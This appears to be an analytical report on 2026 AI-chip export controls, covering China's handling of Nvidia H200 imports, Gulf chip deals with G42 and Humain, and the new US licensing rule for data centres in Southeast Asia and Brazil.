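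Reuters reported in the same month that Chinese customs officials had told customs agents that H200s could not enter the country. Bloomberg had reported a few days earlier that Beijing planned to allow some commercial purchases but bar purchases by the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies. China did not publish either measure. Companies had to apply to the National Development and Reform Commission for each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The commission is China's economic planning agency and does not mainly deal with cybersecurity.

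For months hardly any H200 chips reached China, even though the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers by May, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that month that Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would let any in. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

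By then Beijing had begun to relent. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be below 200,000, whereas a single large data centre can use more than 400,000 of the newer Blackwell chips. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August. Their American licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted most of those chips to stay outside the mainland and told companies they could use them in Hong Kong, which has too few data centres and too little spare electricity for that many.

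About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for import approval in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Small quantities reached the mainland through intermediaries. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan there by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier.

On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong, the average price would have been at most $4,000, far below the market price, so most of the stockpile was probably still unsold.

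The next day, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about Nvidia's halt of H200 supplies to China. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China had already explained its position on American chips many times, the Beijing newspaper 北京日报 reported in *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026). At that point, Washington still allowed the sales, Beijing still withheld approval for large imports, and Nvidia had no plans for further shipments.

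### A security fear or protection for Chinese chipmakers?

Beijing has cited cybersecurity, but it also worries that large imports of American chips would hold back its own chip industry. Both motives could be real. Because they would lead a government to act differently, Beijing's actions give some idea of which matters more.

| | If officials mainly fear foreign control | If officials mainly want to protect Chinese chipmakers |
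|---|---|---|
| When restrictions tighten | When the US moves towards tracking or shut-off functions | When Chinese chips can replace foreign ones |
| Who may not buy | Users whose data or services matter most to the state | Users who could manage with Chinese chips |
| How many chips may enter | None for sensitive uses, no limit for others | As many as Chinese makers cannot supply |
| What happens in a shortage | Restrictions on risky chips remain | Restrictions loosen |

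The timing of the H20 summons fits both explanations. The summons came about a week after the AI Action Plan, as expected if the motive was security, and about two weeks after a foreign competitor returned to the market. The CAC did not act in May, when members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, but that is weak evidence for either explanation because the United States was blocking the H20 at the time.

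Events in 2026 are a better test of Beijing's motives. A House committee passed the Act in March, and in May Nvidia gave all customers access to Fleet Intelligence, which can monitor Hopper chips. If Beijing's main worry had been foreign control, it should have become stricter. Instead it let in the first H200s that summer, because Chinese AI companies were short of computing power. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in training and was still aiming for self-sufficiency.

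The list of excluded users is the best evidence that China sees the chips as a security risk. A government worried about spying or sabotage would first keep the chips out of its armed forces, ministries and power grid. State-owned companies fit this explanation less well, because many of them do no secret work and they are the customers a government can most easily steer towards Huawei.

Even the military exclusion may be loosely applied. In November a journalist asked the foreign ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does a lot of military research, had bought several H200s. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she did not know about the case and criticised the United States' "overstretching of the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*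 (2026).

The order on state-funded data centres looks more like industrial policy than a security measure. It covered any project with state money, however harmless its work, and it treated projects differently depending on whether they had reached 30 per cent completion. A backdoor would be just as dangerous in a data centre that was nearly finished. The expense of replacing chips in an almost complete building may explain part of the distinction, but a government that expected sabotage would probably pay it.

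Placing the chips in Hong Kong is even harder to reconcile with a fear of foreign control. If Washington could disable an H200 in Shenzhen, it could also disable one in Hong Kong, and the same Chinese company would lose the computing power. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, in *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, summarises a Financial Times report that gives a commercial reason: Beijing wanted the chips kept outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers. This preserves the mainland market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers while letting Chinese AI companies train models on American hardware.

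Beijing also wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for inference (running finished models) and to buy H200s for training. This looks like protectionism, because Chinese chips cannot yet match the H200 in training, but it would also make sense as a precaution. A shutdown during inference cuts off a service that millions of people may be using, while one during training delays a future model. Inference is also when customers' data passes through the chips.

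Chinese companies seem fairly relaxed about the risk. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with US export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These cards also run Nvidia's firmware. The government could still block the imports, so the orders show only what the companies want. If Beijing lets most of the cards in, it will be hard to believe that it considers Nvidia's firmware a serious threat outside sensitive sites.

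On balance, protectionism explains more of what China did than security does, particularly the limits on quantity and the easing of restrictions during a shortage. The exclusion of the most sensitive users is better explained by security. The H20 allegations served both purposes, and Beijing didn't need to prove them for companies to become nervous about buying the chip.

China may also fear that Washington will stop selling it chips, which would explain almost all the facts. Washington did stop in April 2025, by blocking exports, and needed no backdoor to do it. A government with this fear would want a domestic chip industry, so it would protect its own chipmakers for security while still buying foreign chips as long as it had to. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* summarises a Heritage Foundation commentary that describes much the same behaviour: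 Beijing wants Nvidia out of its market in the long run but needs its chips for now. If this fear is what drives Beijing, Nvidia could have proved that the H20 had no backdoor and still not have won back the Chinese market.

### The Trusted Platform Module: the same function under Chinese keys

China faced a similar choice about personal computers in the 2000s. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that stores secret keys and can attest to the software a computer runs at startup, much as an AI chip attests to its firmware. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium whose founders included Intel, Microsoft and IBM, wrote the specification. The module's manufacturer normally issues the certificate showing that its keys are genuine.

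Chinese regulations from 1999 required state approval for commercial encryption products and generally prohibited people in China from using foreign ones without that approval. Many manufacturers therefore sold computers in China with no Trusted Platform Module (TPM), or with the TPM switched off.

In 2007 China's cryptography regulator published a specification for the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), a Chinese counterpart to the TPM. The TCM does the same job but uses algorithms that the Chinese state chose: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for condensing data into short fingerprints, and SM4 for encryption. The TPM of the time relied on RSA and SHA-1, both American designs. Chinese companies made the modules, so an organisation in China could check a computer's software without relying on a foreign manufacturer to vouch for the keys.

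The two designs later converged. TPM 2.0, which the consortium published in 2014, no longer tied the module to one set of algorithms, so manufacturers could choose the Chinese ones. Nationz, a Shenzhen company, produced TPM 2.0 chips that supported them. A foreign manufacturer could then sell a PC in China with an American processor and operating system and a Chinese security module.

The precedent suggests that China will accept attestation if it controls the cryptography and the keys. As with the H200, it is hard to tell how much China wanted control and how much it wanted to protect its companies from competition, because the TCM did both. But China did admit the rest of the foreign computer, which it would have had less reason to do if it had only wanted to protect its manufacturers.

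Applying the same solution to AI chips would be harder. A TPM is a cheap, separate component, so a Chinese company can make its own version and a manufacturer can swap it in. The parts of an Nvidia chip that hold its identity and check its firmware are inside the processor, so China could not replace them without Nvidia's help. Even if China added its own module beside the processor, Nvidia would still hold the firmware signing key.

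The TCM also reported to Chinese users, using keys that Chinese organisations vouched for, and no foreign government relied on its reports. An export check has to satisfy the US government, which would have little reason to trust reports from a chip in Shenzhen if only China could vouch for the chip's keys.

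## The Gulf states: accepting security conditions in return for supply

China can turn down American chips because Huawei and other Chinese companies make substitutes. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have no comparable industry, but they have money, land and cheap electricity, and both want to sell computing power abroad. They have accepted American security conditions in return for chips, and the UAE in particular presents this as a free choice. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," says its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

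### Conditions as a sovereign choice

The UAE argues that a state exercises its sovereignty by negotiating terms as well as by refusing them. When a joint US–UAE working group on AI first met in March 2026, Emirati officials said they wanted closer alignment with US technology and standards "while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making". The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026) quotes the phrase from the US State Department's account.

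The embassy also points to precedents. Under a 2009 civilian nuclear agreement with the United States, the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. At Abu Dhabi's airport, American customs officers inspect travellers bound for the United States and enforce US law. In both cases the UAE accepted US restrictions or inspections on its own soil because it wanted the benefits that came with them.

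G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company at the centre of the chip deals, sells a version of this idea to other countries. In January 2026 it announced "Digital Embassies", under which a government could keep its data and AI systems in another country while an agreement between the two states kept them under that government's own laws. Sovereignty would then depend more on the agreement than on who owns the data centre or made the chips.

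Saudi Arabia has reason to accept security conditions because it wants so many chips. Its sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, an AI company, in May 2025. Within 16 months Humain had partnerships with Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and xAI and was preparing for a stock market listing (Arab News, *From launch to IPO*, 2026). In November 2025 it said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). If China cannot yet export AI chips in quantity, only American companies could fill an order of that size.

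The Gulf states agreed to these deals, whereas Congress would impose the Chip Security Act on importers without asking them. But a government can freely agree to terms that leave it dependent. How much the Gulf states have given up depends on what the terms let the US government do later.

### The Microsoft–G42 agreement of 2024

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. American lawmakers distrusted the company because of its investments and dealings in China. G42 cut business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Five months later Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board.

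The investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which, despite its name, is between two companies. Microsoft describes the agreement as a binding framework that the companies developed in close consultation with both governments. Microsoft says it also changed the draft in response to members of Congress from both parties.

Both companies must meet US standards in cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection and responsible AI. They must also follow best practice in "know your customer" checks, which means finding out who a client really is before renting chips to them.

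The agreement's text does not appear to be public. Microsoft mentions auditing standards, but it does not name the auditors or say what the two governments receive or what would happen to G42 after a breach. Outsiders therefore know which subjects the agreement covers but not how strict it is. For example, they cannot tell whether G42 could rent chips to an Emirati subsidiary of a Chinese company.

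### From the campus announcement to delivered chips

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a partnership on AI. The US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes it in a few paragraphs. The United States would support a 1-gigawatt data centre, part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, and the project would meet "robust US security standards". The statement does not specify those standards, who may rent the computers, or what their operators must report. It provided for a joint working group within 30 days, but the group did not meet until ten months later.

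The Emirati company G42 is building the 1-gigawatt data centre, which is called Stargate UAE. The partners announced in May 2025 that two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would operate it.

Washington licensed American companies first. Microsoft received new licences in September 2025, and a month later Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported approvals for Nvidia chip sales worth several billion dollars to Oracle and other American customers. The UAE had agreed to invest in the United States in return. G42 was still waiting for approval, although a spokesperson told Semafor that its security systems exceeded the licence conditions.

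On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and Humain, on condition that both meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* does not describe the requirements. It says BIS would monitor compliance and was discussing the requirements with the companies, so the two sides may not have settled the details by the time of the announcement. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports the deals but calls the condition a "vague mandate" and urges the department to publish it.

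The approvals with known terms are listed below. Microsoft counts its chips as the equivalent number of A100s, an Nvidia model much older and weaker than the GB300.

| Recipient | Approval | Amount | What is known about delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in the UAE | Under the Biden administration | Equal to 21,500 A100s | In the country |
| Microsoft, in the UAE | September 2025 | Equal to 60,400 A100s, supplied as GB300s | Total delivered not public |
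| G42 | November 2025 | Equal to 35,000 GB300s | A first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026 |
| Humain | November 2025 | Equal to 35,000 GB300s | About 27,000 Nvidia chips planned, starting in late 2026 |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | July 2026 | No numerical limit | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 |

The November 2025 approvals were small compared with the companies' plans. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of computing needs roughly 500,000 chips, so G42's allowance would have supplied about 7 per cent of the chips for Stargate UAE. Humain's allowance was about 6 per cent of the 600,000 chips it wanted.

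Construction has also taken time. In late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were not yet operating but were due to start that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain was serving customers in Saudi Arabia with AMD chips by the end of August.

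Humain's latest Nvidia plan covers up to 84 megawatts, starting with Blackwell Ultra chips in the last quarter of 2026 and adding Vera Rubin systems in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). About 60% of the Saudi company's planned capacity will therefore serve a company that the US government can regulate directly.

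### Approval by name

On 10 July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security eased export controls on the UAE by moving it into a more trusted group of countries. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites as a reason the country's military partnership with the United States, including its support during the war with Iran that began in February.

Under the new rule, approved recipients in the UAE can receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them in three groups:

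1. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies.
2. G42 and Core42.
3. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The exemption also requires every end user of the chips to be on the list, so an approved company cannot buy them for an unapproved one. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs disputes press reports that the UAE can now import such goods freely, because BIS still has to approve each recipient by name. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes an earlier voluntary programme that also approved data-centre operators in advance, allowing exports to those that had passed a rigorous compliance review.

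The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027, while the American companies' approvals have no end date. If the two Emirati companies do not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the list. The Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

The rule does not specify what becoming a US company involves. G42 has considered selling some of its shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan summarises in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Microsoft calls G42 "the UAE's sovereign AI company", so the US government is in effect asking a national champion to become a US company or seek permission again.

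By contrast, Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, completed its purchase of 49 per cent of Humain in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Washington has not publicly asked Humain to become American, but the July rule does not exempt Saudi Arabia from licensing.

### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42's compliance programme, the Regulated Technology Environment, is a set of rules and technical controls for data centres that hold restricted American chips. G42 developed it with guidance from both governments and runs the controls itself.

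Semafor describes G42's security measures on site. The company uses only hardware made in Western countries, to avoid a possible Chinese backdoor. It keeps the AI computers physically separate from cameras and cooling systems, so that someone who hacked a camera could not reach the servers. It screens customers, workers and visitors, and bars Chinese nationals from working there. It also monitors activity throughout the buildings in real time, and an unusual rise in computing might mean that a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

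G42 wants to let the United States see more of this. The UAE joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries cooperating on chip supply chains, in January 2026. G42 then announced plans for a "Common Operating Picture", a system that would continuously verify where the chips are, who physically controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also plans to track computing at the level of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The embassy says that G42 is piloting the system and that it will give "US partners" a real-time view.

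Customer checks and usage records could expose a Chinese company that rented computers in Abu Dhabi through an intermediary, which a location check would miss. They would also reduce customers' privacy. An Emirati bank that rented chips from G42 might want to know whether American officials could see when and how much it used them. G42's announcement does not specify which details of a customer's work the system would record or share.

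It also leaves the importer's own company to collect the evidence. As with Nvidia's signed inventories, cryptography would not show that G42's records were complete or true when they were made, so an outside party would have to compare them with the equipment on site. UAE Perspectives, a site that promotes the partnership, promises regular audits, validation by third parties and oversight by both governments. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. But the published accounts do not name an auditor, specify whether inspectors can arrive unannounced, or include any results.

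Washington nonetheless relies on the programme. G42 says that the programme follows BIS guidelines and that chips exported under the November 2025 approval must operate inside it. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42's tracking was voluntary and a "welcome step". The arrangement is probably more credible than a check run by an unknown reseller, because G42 would lose much more from being caught cheating than it could earn from diverting chips, and because Microsoft's president sits on its board. Neither reason would apply to a small data-centre operator with no American investor and no plans to buy more chips.

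Semafor traces the programme partly to the US Cloud Act of 2018, which can oblige American technology companies to hand over data held abroad for a criminal investigation. The UAE and other countries thought such laws weakened their control of their own data, yet the programme now gives the United States a view into Emirati data centres.

### Who could actually stop the computing

None of the published terms requires the chips to have a remote-disable function or a renewable licence. Washington can instead exert control through the companies that operate many of the data centres and through its approval of the next shipment.

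An American operator already has most of the powers that a chip-level control would provide. It manages customers' accounts, decides which jobs run on which machines and installs new firmware. If the Commerce Department ordered Oracle to stop serving a customer in Abu Dhabi, Oracle could close the account without using any function in the chip. It would have strong reasons to obey, because American courts can reach its headquarters, its executives and most of its business. A kill switch would give Washington much the same power and give hackers another target.

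The operator also makes smuggling harder, because its staff can count the machines and notice when one disappears. The US government therefore depends less on a signal from the chip. This may be why American companies could ship chips to the UAE before G42 could. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025), Smith expected that familiarity with G42's precautions would help the company win a licence later.

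Chip-level control would still matter if the American operator lost physical control of the building. If the UAE seized a data centre during a dispute and sent the foreign staff home, local engineers might get the machines running again. A remote disable or an expiring licence inside the chips could prevent that. For Washington this would be insurance against an unlikely event, since a seizure would also cut the UAE off from security updates and future chips. A promise that the chips had no kill switch would give the UAE little protection as long as an American company could turn off the service.

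Where G42 runs the machines itself, Washington has no such operator to instruct. It relies on the Regulated Technology Environment for information and on the licence for enforcement. The approval that ends in April 2027 works much like a renewable licence built into a chip, because it lapses if BIS does nothing. But it controls only deliveries, so if it lapsed, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running and G42 would have time to negotiate.

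Licensing has so far had the most visible effect of the controls. G42 obtained licences under the Biden administration with much the same security measures, then had to persuade a new administration after Trump scrapped the old export rules. Even Microsoft had almost run out of computing capacity in the UAE before its September 2025 approval. Delay is a disadvantage in itself because, as the Middle East Institute points out, better AI chips soon replace the leading ones.

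Nvidia may still introduce chip-level checks, because its new rule requires neoclouds outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence. It has not explained how it will treat G42 if G42 becomes a US company.

### Doubts about enforcement

Many American critics think the conditions are too weak. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) summarises their fear that Beijing could end up renting computing power in the UAE. The UAE's supporters reply that security came first. In May 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, defended the campus by citing "rigorous security guarantees to stop diversion or unauthorised access" (The National, 2025). In July 2026 Talal Al Kaissi, who heads Core42, said the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status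 will strengthen AI security*).

These replies would be more persuasive if the conditions were public. G42 describes its controls in detail, and renting to a Chinese customer would put its whole chip supply at risk. But neither G42 nor the Commerce Department has published evidence that would let outsiders judge whether the controls work. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a data centre's defences would help a burglar, but publishing the rules on who may rent chips and a summary of audit results would not create that risk.

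Senator Elizabeth Warren has a different objection. In the July rule, BIS said it intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment. Warren attacked the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

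The administration justifies the new status by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade and its investment (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Those may be good reasons to favour an ally, but they do not address the concern about a conflict of interest. That concern matters for enforcement because the Commerce Department would also have to act if G42 or MGX broke the rules.

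### Doubts about dependence

Other critics think the Gulf states have accepted too much risk. Hancock describes their AI ambitions as vulnerable to changes at one company, Nvidia, and to any new reluctance in Washington to approve exports. Both worries became pressing in November 2026, when Huang's expected departure from Nvidia gave members of Congress another argument for adding the Chip Security Act and other chip bills to the annual defence bill.

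Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the relationship with Nvidia was now "solid and institutional", because the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, though with more attention to checks on how customers use the chips. Government agreements protect buyers from a change of chief executive, but less so from a change of president, as G42's wait in 2025 showed.

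The two countries also have bargaining power. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the July rule followed its commitment to match spending on AI data centres at home with spending on American ones. If Washington cut off chips, it would put some of that money at risk. This is the best reply to the charge of dependence, and few other importing states could make it.

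G42 has built relationships with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, and Humain works with AMD, Qualcomm and Nvidia. Having several suppliers protects both firms if one vendor runs short of chips or raises its prices, but all of these suppliers are American, so the US government can stop them all from shipping. G42 has also been building computing capacity inside the United States, where it needs no export licence but is entirely under American law.

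## Southeast Asia and Brazil: complying with rules they did not negotiate

The Gulf states agreed to American conditions before most of their chips arrived. On 16 November 2026, the United States announced a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and it took effect three days later. Malaysia had already attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021.

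The rule is an "interim final rule", which takes legal effect before the public comments on it, and it remains in force. BIS normally writes its own rules, but Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### Two licence requirements

Anyone who exports advanced AI chips to the five countries, or transfers them within one, needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), gives "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason and lets the Commerce Secretary add more countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access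 to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The other requirement depends on who will use the computing power, and it applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS decides applications case by case.

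Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's reading of the rule, puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance. BIS uses this measure to rate chips:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is about 15,800. Roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, reach the threshold, which is a small cluster by current standards. ByteDance alone had received about 10,000 H200s, which have the same rating, by August 2026. A Chinese start-up could still rent a few hundred H100s in Johor without anyone needing a licence under this part of the rule.

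An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several buildings if the buildings share work and data as a single system. Morrison Foerster also point out that the requirement covers later changes of use. The rule therefore applies to chips that an importer has already bought and is running. If a Malaysian company bought chips to serve local banks and two years later rented most of them to Alibaba, it would need a licence at that point, even if it had bought the chips second-hand.

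Recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos that a customer sees, are exempt. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) gives the online retailer Sea Limited and TikTok's local operations as examples of companies that may benefit. But a cluster that recommends videos could also train a language model, and a location check cannot show which it is doing. Operators will have to find out who ultimately owns each customer and, if they rely on this exemption, what the customer runs.

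Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Their chips will keep working if they miss the deadline, but Washington can withhold the next shipment, as it can in the Gulf. Countries that "tolerate evasion" could also face import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls, so a government that ignored the rule would risk more than its data-centre industry.

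### What the governments said

Singapore responded within hours. In a joint statement, two ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and discussing its scope with the US authorities. They were also "exploring how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They did not define trusted access, which could mean something like the UAE's list of approved companies.

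Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, used the same phrase in San Francisco on 17 November. Asked whether Megaspeed had damaged relations with Washington, she said it was useful to consider the whole relationship and "not just one part of it, at one point in time" (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). She wanted legitimate businesses to keep their access, and she did not dispute Washington's right to restrict the chips.

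Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, went further, saying that operators should comply because the chips are strategic assets, and that the rule will give investors "clear direction", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Yet on the same day he asked American officials to explain how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry would notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements.

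He did object to the suggestion that Malaysia was a smuggling route. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips in breach of US rules. It could not "simply accuse" anyone, he said, and would need names and shipping manifests before it could act.

Six days later the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Such a trade blacklisting mainly restricts the supply of American goods and technology to the listed companies, so Malaysia may have done more than US law required.

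Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that her country was "prepared" for the rule. She said Thailand did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and "seeking industry input", according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026).

Brazil differs from the other four countries on the list because none of the seven blacklisted companies is there, so the Megaspeed affair does not explain its inclusion. The summary of the rule nonetheless gives the same reason for including all five.

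The Southeast Asian officials were worried about investment, their countries' reputations and the standard of evidence. Unlike the Chinese regulator, they did not allege that American chips contained backdoors. This may be because they trust the hardware, but the accusation would also put American investment at risk. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion of approved investment, compared with about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. None of the four countries has a domestic substitute for Nvidia's chips. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence that they think the conditions are fair.

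### Enforcing controls under local law

Malaysia and Singapore had both acted against chip diversion before the November rule, using their own laws.

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through the country, needed a Malaysian strategic trade permit. The ministry relied on a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires a company to give at least 30 days' notice before moving an item that is not on the official control list but that it knows or suspects will be misused.

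An exporter who moves chips without a permit breaks Malaysian law, regardless of American rules, which gives Malaysia its own reason to stop the shipment. A Malaysian official decides whether to grant the permit. But a smuggler is unlikely to apply, so the system depends on honest exporters or alert customs officers. On 13 November 2026, sixteen months after Malaysia announced the permit requirement, the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country. The permit system had therefore probably not produced a reliable record of where chips went.

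The permit also does not cover remote rental, since the chips never leave Malaysia. The government has considered filling this gap. On 12 November, four days before the American announcement, Johari said it was considering a law that would let it monitor data-centre operations, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could give Malaysia much of the information Washington wants, but Washington might not rely on it, because a government eager for investment has a motive to overlook violations.

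Singapore has used its law against fraud. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would end up with the servers they were buying. The government said the servers came from two American companies, Dell and Super Micro, had gone on to Malaysia, and might contain Nvidia chips. Because the alleged crime was lying to the seller, a Singapore court can punish the deception on which smuggling often depends without enforcing an American export rule.

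In their November 2026 statement, the ministries draw the same distinction. Singapore does "not condone" companies that use their association with it to evade other countries' laws, but it promises to "act against" those who break its own. This is a sensible position for a small trading state, because it can show Washington arrests and charges without having to treat every American restriction as Singapore law.

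Singapore's investigation of false declarations now extends to Megaspeed. Its home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI have done little to help despite repeated requests, especially in the case involving Super Micro. American help matters in that case because Super Micro has its headquarters in the United States, where Singapore's police cannot collect documents or question staff on their own authority.

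The complaint comes from one side. Investigators often have reasons to withhold evidence while their own case is open, and the United States is also investigating Super Micro. Still, Singapore had asked to be treated as a partner in enforcement, and Washington soon put it on a list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

The United States also asks importing states for help. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested to trace Nvidia chips. Ang cites a report that they found server racks with no AI chips in them, which suggested that nobody had ever installed the chips there. A location check or a Malaysian-style permit would not have produced that evidence, because officials had to enter the building to find it. Despite this help, Indonesia now needs American licences on the same terms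 as the others.

### Conditions that arrive after the investment

Until November, a data centre in Malaysia could generally rent American chips to a Chinese company without breaking US export law. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that export controls did not apply to providing computing power over a network. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

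Businesses grew up around renting out computing power. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, one of the companies blacklisted on 24 November, had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Such an arrangement now needs a licence if the rented computing power is above the threshold. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so operators may also have to worry about their past contracts.

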